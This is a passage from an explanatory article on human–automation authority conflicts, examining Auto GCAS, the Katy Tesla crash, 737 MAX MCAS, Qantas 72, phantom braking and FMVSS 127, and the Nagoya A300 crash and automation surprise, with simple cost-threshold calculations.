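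Auto GCAS replaces the pilot's judgement when it has failed or is missing. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014 and that it saved two pilots within four months. In the first save, it pulled an aircraft out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, describes a later case in which a trainee lost consciousness under high g-forces. The F-16 rolled upright and began to climb, and the pilot came round and added to the pull himself. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, cites an account that lists the rescue of an unconscious pilot as the fourth confirmed save.

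Later totals differ slightly. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. Both pages are undated, so one may be older. The potential benefit is large, since flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). The laboratory says that the system can prevent 98% of these deaths, but checking that figure would require counting the crashes it failed to prevent as well as the saves. A complete record of conflicts would also include unnecessary activations and the times a pilot overrode the system.

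### Who should have the last word

Charles Billings, a physician and aviation researcher at NASA, argued in the 1990s that pilots must remain in command because they are responsible for the safety of the flight. He thought designers therefore had to keep pilots involved and well informed, and make sure they could predict and monitor what the automation does. If a machine can overrule pilots, they may be unable to keep the flight safe even though they are still responsible for it.

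A driver or pilot should not take the blame for a command they could not stop, which is a strong argument against giving a controller unlimited authority. Limiting that authority also lets the human act on information the controller lacks, such as a passenger's shout that there is a child behind the car. But this assumes that the human is able to override the controller, and the unconscious F-16 trainee was not.

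In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue that the rule that "the human must have final authority over the automation" is right in some contexts but not others. They use probability theory to defend letting a machine take authority on its own initiative. Inagaki limits this argument to situations in which a human has too little time to respond.

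An invented calculation shows why time matters so much. Let p be the probability that the danger is real when the controller detects one, and q the probability that the operator would deal with a real danger in time. C is the cost of a crash and F is the cost of an unnecessary takeover. If the operator would correctly ignore every false alarm, a takeover is worthwhile when

p(1 − q)C > (1 − p)F.

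Suppose p is 0.9, C is 1,000 and F is 100. With half a second left, q might be 0.2. The left side is then 720 and the right side is 10, so the controller should act. With ten seconds left, q might be 0.99. The left side falls to 9, so the controller should leave the decision to the operator.

The calculation depends on numbers that someone has to measure. If the controller is often wrong, p falls and Billings's position becomes stronger. F can also be very high, because braking hard on a motorway for an obstacle that isn't there may cause a crash. Billings and Inagaki seem to disagree less over the unconscious pilot than over who should set these values and how much evidence a designer needs before overruling a person who is awake.

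### The crash in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. The street had a speed limit of 30 mph and ended at a junction where drivers had to turn right, but the car went straight on. The US National Transportation Safety Board says in its preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a trained controller. Data from the car indicated that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph when it crashed.

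Fortune (2026) reports that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. His statement doesn't necessarily contradict the data, since he could have engaged the system and then overridden it. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that the speed was 73 mph and that the accelerator was still down after the crash, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. Its preliminary report doesn't explain why the driver pressed the pedal or establish whether the system was still steering when the car failed to turn. The finding about the accelerator identifies the source of the speed command, but it doesn't settle whether the car should have followed it.

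On the preliminary facts, the car followed the simple version of Billings's rule, because the driver had final control over its speed. Whether that was right depends on why he pressed the pedal. If he was unconscious, he had full authority without making a decision. If he mistook the accelerator for the brake, the car sped up when he meant to slow down. Only a deliberate press would have expressed his judgement, and even then the woman in the house had no say. Billings's fuller position requires an operator who is involved and informed, which an unconscious driver can't be.

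Inagaki's argument looks stronger here, but a takeover would have needed a reliable way to recognise the emergency. Drivers sometimes press the accelerator to the floor for good reasons, such as getting clear of a railway crossing. On this street, the software would have had to combine the pedal position with the speed limit and where the road ended. It would also have had to act early, because a car travelling at 73 mph (32.6 metres per second) and braking at 8 m/s² needs about 67 metres to stop. Auto GCAS can wait until the last moment because it has terrain data and its pilots are normally far from the terrain, whereas a car on a residential street is always close to something it could hit.

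A limit might have been easier to justify than a full takeover. Some cars already reduce power if the driver floors the accelerator from a standstill with a wall just ahead. In a moving car, a soft limit could require the driver to take a second, deliberate action before the speed rose far above 30 mph. An unconscious driver could not have done this, but a driver escaping from danger still could have, after a short delay. At 73 mph the car had almost six times the energy it would have had at 30, so a limit could have made the crash much less violent even if it failed to prevent it.

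Blending the two commands would have been a poor substitute. With the driver's accelerator command at 100%, the controller's at zero and the controller's weight α at 0.6, the car would still have received 40% power as it neared the end of the road.

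## When the machine acts on a false reading

In the Katy crash, the driver's command outweighed the machine's, but on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, a conventional automated program called MCAS kept overruling the pilots. It repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because one sensor wrongly showed it was too high. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

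### What MCAS did

According to The Independent, the MAX's engines are bigger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, which changed its aerodynamics. When the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) is large, the engine housings add lift ahead of the centre of gravity, so the nose rises more easily and the pilot feels less resistance in the control column than certification rules require. Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to make the MAX handle like its predecessors in this situation (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*).

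MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. It could act only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted. If the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser towards nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. At low speed it could move it by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about 9.3 seconds. Boeing's first version, meant for tight turns at high speed, had a limit of 0.6 degrees. Boeing raised the limit when it extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser has less effect.

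The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. If that sensor read too high, MCAS had no way to detect the error.

The pilots could stop MCAS with the thumb switches that move the stabiliser electrically, but using them also reset it. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS checked the sensor again and, if the reading was still high, could move the stabiliser another 2.5 degrees. Repeating the movement makes some sense with a working sensor, because the reading falls as the nose comes down, but the reading from a sensor stuck 20 degrees too high stays high. If a pilot corrected only 1 degree after each full movement, the stabiliser would end up 1.5 degrees further nose-down every time, or 4.5 degrees after three rounds.

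Pulling back on the control column didn't stop MCAS either. On earlier 737s, pulling back interrupted any automatic nose-down movement of the stabiliser. Boeing disabled that cutout for MCAS, because MCAS was supposed to work when a pilot was already pulling back, as in a tight turn. The column still moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces behind the stabiliser, but a stabiliser far enough out of position can overpower them. To stop MCAS for good, the pilots had to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor with two cutout switches on the centre console, then move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

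MCAS didn't assess the pilots' corrections. It paused when they made them, then read the same sensor again. Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, overstates what it did by using it as an example of a machine that mistakes a human's correction for an error and ignores the circumstances. In Wen's terms, the conflict began with observation.

### Lion Air 610

The aircraft's left sensor, replaced the day before the crash, read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated it. The crew of the previous flight had the same trouble but had help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit. They used the cutout switches and flew on to Jakarta, adjusting the stabiliser by hand. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), a summary of the Indonesian investigation, notes that their defect entry was incomplete and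 that nobody fixed the fault before the next flight.

Flight 610 took off at about 06:20 local time. As the nose lifted, the captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning that continued for most of the flight. The two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes, because the computers use the angle of attack to correct both. At 06:21:53, the first officer asked the air traffic controller for somewhere to hold and reported a flight control problem.

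When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down for about ten seconds. The captain corrected it with his thumb switch. The crew then extended the flaps again, which disabled MCAS. They had no way of knowing why the movements had stopped, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. At about 06:25 they retracted the flaps again and MCAS resumed.

For the next six minutes, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down and the captain trimmed it back up, more than 20 times. His corrections kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. About a minute before the crash, he handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, so each cycle left the stabiliser further nose-down.

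At 06:31:09, the captain told the air traffic controller that he could not determine his altitude because his instruments disagreed. At 06:31:23, he asked the controller to keep the airspace 3,000 feet above and below him clear. At 06:31:35, he said "five thou", apparently meaning 5,000 feet. The flight recorder stopped at 06:31:54, so the flight lasted a little under 12 minutes, not the 13 that Euronews (2019) and others reported.

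### Ethiopian 302

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2019) describes how Flight 302's left sensor failed shortly after takeoff at 05:38 UTC. It soon read about 74 degrees, while the right sensor read 15. Once the flaps were in and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 degrees on the cockpit scale, its 2.5-degree limit. The pilots brought it back only to 2.4. Five seconds later, MCAS started again and took it to 0.4. The pilots corrected to 2.3, and the first officer called for the cutout switches.

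This was the action Boeing had recommended after the Lion Air crash, and MCAS could no longer move the stabiliser. But the stabiliser was still too far nose-down, the engines were still at take-off power and the aircraft was accelerating past its maximum operating speed. The air pressed so hard on the tail that the first officer could not turn the trim wheel. After about two and a half minutes, someone evidently restored the electrical power, since the recorder shows two brief nose-up corrections with the thumb switches. Five seconds after the second correction, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 2.3 to 1.0. The aircraft dived and hit the ground at 05:44, six minutes after take-off.

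### How far the crews contributed

Indonesian investigators blamed a combination of design, training, maintenance and crew performance for the first crash. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) attributes the second crash to MCAS alone. The US and French investigators who had taken part objected in public, which is rare.

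The NTSB did not dispute that MCAS pushed the nose down, but argued that the crew could still have recovered by following existing procedures, above all by reducing thrust. It published its comments separately after the Ethiopian bureau left them out of the final report (NTSB, 2022). The Ethiopian investigators blamed the sensor's failure on electrical faults dating from the aircraft's manufacture, whereas the NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. The NTSB also called the finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent the information to all MAX operators four months before the crash.

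The BEA (2023), the French investigation bureau, accepted the findings on MCAS but wanted an analysis of what the crew did between the sensor's failure and the first MCAS activation. That period matters because the pilots already had a stall warning, disagreeing instruments and high thrust. If they had slowed the aircraft then, they might have been able to turn the manual trim wheel later.

The American criticism is harder to reconcile with the NTSB's own recommendations of September 2019. In them, the NTSB pointed out that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an unwanted MCAS movement in a simulator without the other alarms a failed sensor would cause. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved 1.1 degrees. A US congressional committee later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a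 simulator, long enough for the stabiliser to move the full 2.5 degrees.

The Ethiopian crew's high airspeed probably reduced their chances, and their training deserves scrutiny, but that doesn't make the design acceptable. The Lion Air captain corrected the stabiliser more than 20 times without knowing that MCAS existed, and the Ethiopian crew used the right switches and still lost the aircraft. A design that depends on the pilot's response needs evidence that ordinary crews can respond correctly while facing all the alarms at once.

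### The redesign

The MAX stayed grounded worldwide for 20 months, according to Flightradar24. Boeing's new software compares both angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees with the flaps retracted. The sensors differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 on the Ethiopian one, so this check would have disabled MCAS on both.

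MCAS also now acts only once each time the angle of attack rises, instead of starting again every five seconds, and its total movement can never exceed what the pilots can counteract by pulling the column. This limit matters most if the first two changes fail, for example because ice affects both sensors in the same way. The US aviation regulator also required simulator training that covers MCAS.

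Two sensors can show that one of them is wrong, but not which one. Boeing's software therefore leaves MCAS off when the sensors disagree, which is acceptable because the MAX can fly safely without it. An aircraft that depends on its protections all the time needs a third sensor, so that the two that agree can outvote the faulty one.

### Three sensors on Qantas 72

Qantas flight 72 had three sensors, but they did not protect it from a false reading. On 7 October 2008, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its flight control computers suddenly pitched the nose down. Passengers not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. The aircraft pitched down again less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

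All three sensors were working, but one of the units that process their readings and pass them on began sending brief spikes of false data, including an angle of attack of 50.6 degrees. Australian investigators found that the unit had probably labeled altitude data as angle of attack.

The flight control computers normally averaged the first two readings and used the third to check them. When a spike appeared, they kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but if a second arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could accept it as genuine. With a true angle of about 2 degrees, the average would then be (2 + 50.6) / 2, or about 26 degrees, far above the point at which an A330's envelope protection lowers the nose.

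This too was conventional automation. The captain pulled back on his sidestick and at first got no response, because an Airbus places hard limits on the pilot's commands. The false command lasted less than two seconds, and then the aircraft responded to him. The investigators knew of no other case in 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft. Airbus changed the filtering.

The filter would have passed a test that injected one spike, because the flaw appeared only with two spikes a particular interval apart. That is a good reason to vary the timing of faults in tests as well as their size.

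### Why cars brake for nothing

The road equivalent is phantom braking, in which a car brakes sharply for a shadow, a bridge or a bend in the guardrail. Sometimes a sensor or a computer has failed, but more often the radar or camera has recorded something real and the software has misinterpreted it. Modern emergency braking systems commonly use a trained neural network to interpret the camera images and conventional rules to decide when to brake.

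Some false stops are a consequence of sensible design. The comparison of costs that can justify a takeover also applies to braking. Let p be the probability that there is an obstacle ahead, C_miss the cost of failing to brake for a real one, and C_false the cost of braking for nothing. If the driver does nothing and braking would prevent the crash, the car should brake when

pC_miss > (1 − p)C_false.

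Collecting the terms in p gives

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If missing an obstacle does 99 times as much harm as stopping for nothing, the car should brake whenever the probability of an obstacle is above 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%, so it should brake even when it is 98% likely that nothing is there.

Real obstacles are also rare, which makes false stops even more common. Suppose a car passes 10,000 harmless shadows for every stationary vehicle in its lane, and its software mistakes one shadow in 1,000 for a vehicle and detects 99% of real ones. For every 10,000 shadows, it produces an average of ten false detections and 0.99 true ones, so only 0.99 / 10.99 = 9% of detections are correct. Because 9% is well above the 1% threshold, a car that follows the formula brakes at every detection, and about ten in eleven of those stops are for shadows.

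The driver sees only the ten and may conclude that the system is useless, even though it would be right to brake each time on the evidence it has. Better recognition reduces this conflict. If the software mistook only one shadow in 100,000 for a vehicle, about nine detections in ten would be real.

The harm from each kind of error also changes from moment to moment. If a lorry is close behind, a false stop might do ten times as much harm, which raises the threshold for braking to 10 / (10 + 99), or 9%. An attentive driver also raises the threshold, even with no lorry behind. If she would avoid the obstacle unaided 95% of the time, the expected harm from a miss falls from 99 to 4.95 and the threshold rises to 17%. A car that monitored both the lorry and the driver could therefore make fewer false stops without recognising shadows any better. But it would have to assess both correctly, and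 a driver who looks attentive may still have missed the obstacle.

### Complaints and crash data

In February 2022, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. By June it had 758. The complaints mainly concerned cars using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, so many of these events may not have been emergency braking. In February, NHTSA also had 278 complaints about emergency braking in 1.7 million Honda cars, about a fifth as many per car as it had for Tesla at the time. The difference may partly reflect how often owners used the systems and how readily they complained.

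Truck drivers report the same problem. Land Line's *NHTSA* counts 18 complaints in an investigation of Freightliner trucks that opened in 2023 and was still active in late 2026. Some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. In comments on a proposed rule for heavy vehicles, truckers blamed guardrails on bends and shadows from overpasses. These comments show what can set off the brakes, but because people volunteered them, they can't show how often this happens.

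A fault outside the sensors can produce a false reading. In October 2021, Tesla recalled 11,704 cars after an ordinary software error in an update interrupted communication between two computer chips. The trained vision networks then ran inconsistently and could output wrong speeds for other vehicles, which triggered false warnings and braking.

Drivers seem to tolerate emergency braking fairly well. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, checked cars brought to dealers for service and found front crash prevention switched on in 93% of them, but lane-keeping aids on in only about half. The checks took place several years ago, before some of the most widely reported cases, and they don't show whether those owners had experienced a false stop.

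The benefits are much clearer in crash data. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) cites IIHS estimates that cars with emergency braking have 50% fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead, and that those with pedestrian detection have 25 to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes. However, the IIHS found no benefit for pedestrians on dark roads without street lights, and NHTSA reports that 77% of pedestrian deaths occur in the dark.

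A partnership between carmakers and the US government later found a similar reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead, of 46% on older models and 52% on those from 2021 to 2023. It estimated a reduction of only 9% in crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. Two independent analyses thus strongly support the benefit of braking for vehicles, while the benefit for pedestrians is real but its size is much less certain.

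Crash statistics count only collisions, so they omit false stops that frighten someone but cause no crash. People don't file complaints about crashes that were avoided, so complaint counts omit those. Dividing one count by the other would therefore not give the true ratio of harm to benefit.

### What the US rule requires

The US standard for emergency braking, FMVSS 127, applies to new cars and light trucks. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires the system to warn the driver and brake for an imminent collision with a vehicle ahead at any speed between 10 and 145 km/h, and for pedestrians at up to 73 km/h.

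In tests, the car must stop by itself from any speed up to 80 km/h without touching a stationary vehicle ahead. Tests from 70 to 100 km/h also include some braking by the driver, starting a second after the warning. These requirements are much harder to meet than the low-speed braking that carmakers had voluntarily agreed to fit. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 8 metres to stop from 40 km/h, but 31 metres from 80. It must therefore start braking four times as far away, when the obstacle is smaller in the camera image and the driver may still intend to steer around it.

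The rule also limits false braking. When the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, or between two parked cars, the system may not add 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking. The tests take place in dry weather, away from low sun, on a track without overhead structures, so a system could pass and still brake for the overpass shadows the truckers describe.

Manufacturers are not allowed to provide a general off switch. They may allow deactivation in low-range four-wheel drive, in tow mode or when another system would interfere with the braking, and they may fit a secure switch in police vehicles. Otherwise the system has to return to its normal setting each time the driver starts the car. If a fault or a blocked sensor stops it from meeting the standard, a warning light must come on.

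The rule bans a switch, but not every override. In the stationary-vehicle test, the driver releases the accelerator within half a second of the warning, so the test doesn't cover a driver who keeps pressing it. Many existing systems cancel the braking when the driver presses the accelerator firmly. This lets the driver override a false stop, but it would also have let the driver in Katy cancel a real one.

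Carmakers challenged the rule in court and, according to Carrier Management (2025), called the no-contact requirement at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) unrealistic. By then NHTSA had clarified some details and refused most of their requests for changes. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) describes how the litigation and a regulatory freeze under the Trump administration left carmakers unsure when the rule would take effect, and in what form.

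On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. The change was still open to public comment, although the announcement's title, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes it sound final. NHTSA also asked for data on false braking. In 2024 it had judged the technology ready to mandate and expected the rule to save at least 362 lives a year. The 2026 proposal cited preliminary tests in which 2025 model-year cars struggled at high speed and in low light.

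Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary in a statement reprinted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). The group found it especially odd that the government was speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking. The test results support giving carmakers more time to meet the hardest requirements, but they don't justify delaying the easier ones.

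### When in doubt, act or do nothing

| | Source of the reading | Time for the human | What the human could cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MCAS | One angle-of-attack sensor | 9 seconds per full movement, then a 5-second pause | Each movement with the thumb switches, or all of them with the cutout switches, but not by pulling the column |
| Qantas 72 | Three sensors, with a faulty unit passing on the data | Less than 2 seconds | Nothing until the false command ended |
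| Phantom braking | Camera, radar or both | A second or two if another car is close behind | Often the braking, by pressing the accelerator |

During phantom braking, the person in most danger may be in the car behind. Suppose both cars are doing 110 km/h, 30 metres apart, and the first brakes at 5 m/s². After two seconds the gap has shrunk to 20 metres and the second car is closing at 36 km/h. Unlike the first driver, the second can't cancel the braking by pressing the accelerator, and has no warning that the stop is false.

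The braking formula also shows what was wrong with the original MCAS. For a car, missing a real obstacle is usually far worse than stopping for nothing, but for MCAS a false activation was the worse error. A missed activation would make the column feel lighter than it should in a rare manoeuvre, while a false one could crash the aircraft. If a false activation is 99 times as harmful as a missed one, the threshold is 99 / (99 + 1), so MCAS should act only when the probability that it is needed exceeds 99%. A single sensor could hardly provide that much certainty. Boeing had rated a false activation as much less serious than this because it expected pilots to correct it quickly.

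A second sensor therefore helps MCAS and an emergency brake in opposite ways. Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm once in 1,000 checks and misses one real danger in 100, and that their errors are independent. If the controller acts only when both sensors raise an alarm, false alarms fall to one in a million, but it misses almost 2% of real dangers. If it acts when either one does, it misses only one danger in 10,000, but false alarms rise to about two in 1,000. The redesigned MCAS requires its sensors to agree. An emergency brake doesn't always have time to wait for agreement, but it can respond in stages, with a warning or light braking when one sensor detects something and full braking when the second confirms it.

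## When pilots or drivers do not know which mode the machine is in

Mode confusion can make an operator work against a controller even when no sensor has failed. A mode determines what a lever, pedal or switch does. On a keyboard, for example, caps lock determines whether the same key types "a" or "A".

Suppose a car has three modes. In manual, the driver steers and controls the speed. In cruise, the car holds its speed and the driver steers. In hands-free, the car does both.

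| Event | Real mode | Mode the driver has in mind | What the car does if she lets go of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| She presses the hands-free button | Hands-free | Hands-free | Holds its speed and lane |
| The lane markings fade and the automatic steering stops | Cruise | Hands-free | Holds its speed but drifts |
| She taps the brake behind a lorry | Manual | Hands-free | Slows down and drifts |

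A driver can lose track of the mode when the lane markings fade and the car stops steering but keeps holding its speed. She did nothing to change the mode, and the car feels the same, so a small dashboard icon may be the only sign of the change. She makes a different mistake if she taps the brake without knowing that braking cancels the automation. A clearer signal would help her notice the first change, but the braking rule calls for training or a simpler design. Software can search a complete table of the car's modes for both kinds of problem before the car goes on sale.

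### China Airlines 140

On 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300-600R arriving from Taipei crashed at Nagoya, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. Japanese investigators found no malfunction that contributed to the crash. The autopilot was conventional automation, and it worked as Airbus had designed it to.

Pilots who abandon a landing "go around", which means they add thrust, climb away and try again. On the A300, a pilot selects go-around mode with the GO lever, a small lever under the knob of each thrust lever. The GO lever moves in the same direction as the thrust levers do when a pilot reduces thrust, so a pilot can easily trigger the mode by accident.

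The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) reconstructs the last 100 seconds from the flight recorders. The first officer was flying the approach by hand at about 1,070 feet when he accidentally triggered the GO lever. Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path. The captain noticed within five seconds and soon told him to "disengage it". Thirteen seconds after the mistake, one of the pilots switched on both autopilots, perhaps to return to the descent path. Go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots commanded a climb.

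On the captain's instructions, the first officer kept pushing the control wheel forward, which moved the elevators towards nose-down. The autopilot countered by tilting the whole stabiliser towards nose-up, from 5.3 degrees to its limit of 12.3, in 17 seconds. For a while the two roughly cancelled out and the aircraft descended, which hid the problem. But the stabiliser has about three times the area of the elevators, and the nose began to rise.

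The first officer apparently pressed the thumb switch for the stabiliser three times, but the switch has no effect while an autopilot is on. He turned the autopilots off 44 seconds after triggering the lever. This made the switch work again, but the stabiliser stayed at its limit. "Sir, I still cannot push it down," he told the captain. The cockpit recorder did not pick up the sound of the switch again until 22 seconds after he turned the autopilots off.

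By then the aircraft's stall protection had detected a high angle of attack and increased the thrust to maximum. This made matters worse because the A300's engines hang below the wings, so extra thrust pushes the nose up. The captain took over, pushed the wheel fully forward and reduced the thrust, then gave up on landing and increased the thrust again. The nose rose to almost 53 degrees. The aircraft climbed to about 1,730 feet, stalled and crashed.

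### An override that worked against the crew

The captain knew at least some of the time that the aircraft was in go-around mode, and he told the first officer so twice. But the crew apparently didn't know how to leave that mode. Pressing the land mode button, the obvious choice for a pilot who wants to land, could not cancel it. They first had to select a new mode for the vertical path and another for the direction. Selecting only a vertical mode would have removed the words "GO AROUND" from the display while leaving part of the function active, and the manual did not explain this.

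The crew also seem to have misunderstood the override. The effect of pushing the wheel with more than 15 kilograms of force depended on the mode.

| Autopilot mode | Effect of a hard push | Stabiliser |
|---|---|---|
| Most modes | The autopilot disconnects | Stops moving |
| Go-around, and the last part of an automatic landing | The pilot moves the elevators, but the autopilot stays on | Keeps moving against the pilot |
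| Go-around above 400 feet, after a 1993 modification | The autopilot disconnects | Stops moving |

The Nagoya aircraft did not have the 1993 modification. Airbus had intended the override in go-around mode for a pilot whose autopilot was malfunctioning. It let him control the elevators but left the autopilot in control of the stabiliser, so the longer he pushed, the further the stabiliser moved against him. The manual warned of this danger, but it also described the override as a protection and didn't explain when to use it.

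The investigators thought the captain might have expected to overpower the autopilot because he had flown Boeing 747s. A300 pilots may have come to the same belief because they were allowed to help the autopilot join the descent path by pressing on the wheel, and may have assumed that this worked throughout the approach.

The crew could also have stopped the stabiliser by disconnecting the autopilots before it had moved far, or by turning the trim wheels on the centre console by hand. Turning the wheels disconnects the automatic trim, according to FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*. A captain at Helsinki had recovered from a very similar situation in 1989 by using the trim wheel.

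The trim wheels turn whenever the stabiliser moves, but the cockpit was dark and the pilots were probably looking at the runway. Airbus's original alarm sounded when the stabiliser moved in either manual or automatic flight. The British regulator wanted it to sound less often during automatic landings, and Airbus responded by disabling it whenever the autopilot was on. This fixed a minor annoyance but removed the only signal that could have alerted the crew without their having to look for it.

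### Three earlier incidents and a postponed repair

Pilots had fought the autopilot's use of the stabiliser in three serious incidents before Nagoya. The first was in 1985, the second at Helsinki, and the third at Moscow in 1991, when an Airbus A310 pitched up to about 88 degrees and slowed to 30 knots. It climbed and fell four times before the crew recovered.

After the 1985 incident, Airbus made the autopilot disconnect when a pilot pushed hard on the controls, but not in go-around mode. In June 1993 it offered a modification that extended this to go-around mode above 400 feet, and classed it as "recommended". China Airlines decided to install it when the flight computers next needed repair, but none of them needed repair before the crash. The investigators concluded that the modification would have prevented the dangerous stabiliser position.

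Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission lists twelve causal factors, and at least four lie outside the crew's conduct: the missing alarm, the stall protection's extra thrust, the postponed modification, and the failure of Airbus and the French authorities to make it compulsory in time. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, understates this when it describes the investigation as focused primarily on crew error.

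A week after the crash, Taiwan's authorities ordered China Airlines to complete the modification promptly, and the airline finished it by September. France made it compulsory in August 1994 and gave operators two years to comply. The FAA allowed 60 days from November. After the modification, a pilot who pushed hard on the controls below 400 feet during a go-around could still drive the stabiliser the wrong way. The NTSB had asked for an autopilot that disconnects at any altitude and in any mode, and for an alert whenever the stabiliser moves. US certification rules now require that an autopilot not create a potential hazard when the crew override it by force.

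### What pilots report about automation surprises

Researchers call it an "automation surprise" when a machine departs from what its operator expects and the operator notices only because it behaves oddly. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) studied how pilots use the flight management system, the computer that stores a route and guides the aircraft along it. They first gathered pilots' reports and their own observations of difficulties with the system, then ran an experiment on how well pilots understood it and kept track of what it was doing.

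Training and experience made pilots proficient at standard tasks. But Sarter and Woods found that even pilots with considerable experience had trouble following the system's status in some situations and did not fully understand how it worked. Sarter and Woods partly blamed displays that made its workings hard to see. In *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation*, they also report that pilots were surprised when the system changed mode without a command, either because it had reached a target or to protect the aircraft.

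A Boeing 747 landing in Tahiti in September 1993 shows how serious such a change can be. The pilots had turned off the autopilot but left the automatic throttle on. At a set point on the approach, the automation started a go-around. The pilot held the thrust levers back and continued the landing, but one lever slipped from his grip and its engine went to full thrust. The aircraft veered off the runway and stopped in a lagoon. Everyone got out, with four minor injuries.

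In a survey analysed by de Boer and Dekker (2017) in *Models of Automation Surprise*, 200 Dutch airline pilots answered a question about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 described a case. From the same survey, de Boer and Hurts, in *Automation surprise*, estimated that each pilot had about three surprises a year. The median pilot made 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise in 110 flights. About 90% of the reported surprises did not put the aircraft in an undesired state, and only one led to damage.

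### Poor knowledge or normal operation

These figures make surprise look like a normal part of flying, whereas Sarter and Woods emphasise what pilots don't know. The two views are partly compatible, and De Boer and Dekker cite Sarter and Woods in support of their own. De Boer and Dekker argue mainly against a model by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in which operators trust the machine too much and stop checking it. They prefer a model in which pilots keep interpreting what they see to match what they expect until the mismatch becomes too large, and they tested both models against the survey.

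| Question | If overtrust is the main cause | If pilots are making sense of a complex system | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did your trust in the system fall? | Considerably | Not necessarily | 59% no change, 9% a large fall |
| Who or what revealed the surprise? | Often an alarm or a colleague | Often the pilot | 89% the pilot, 7% an alarm, 5% a colleague |
| What caused it? | Too much trust, poor awareness | Poor knowledge of the automation | 63% "system malfunction", 24% wrong input, 19% lack of knowledge |

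The answers on trust are the best evidence for De Boer and Dekker's view. The 89% figure is weaker evidence, because pilots can't report a surprise they never noticed. The Nagoya crew knew that something was wrong but apparently never discovered the stabiliser's position.

The answers on causes need the most interpretation. De Boer and Dekker take "system malfunction" to mean that the pilot misunderstood the system, since aircraft systems rarely fail. That is probably true of many cases, but they did not check any of them. They report that too much trust made up 12% of the 315 reasons pilots gave, and poor awareness 8%. The 63%, however, must be a percentage of the 180 surprises, because 63% of 315 is 198, more than the total number of surprises. As a share of surprises, too much trust rises to 21% and poor awareness to 14%. If the 19% for lack of knowledge is also a share of surprises, pilots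 blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge.

Testing pilots' knowledge directly provides better evidence that knowledge matters. When 202 airline pilots had to explain five unexpected actions by aircraft automation, the share of complete and correct answers ranged from 19% to 86% across the five cases. Understanding fell as the automation became more complex, and pilots with more flying experience did no better. Surprise caused by poor knowledge can therefore be normal, because ordinary, experienced pilots have these gaps. This is a reason to simplify the modes and displays first, then use training to address the remaining gaps.

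### Ford's research on hands-free driving

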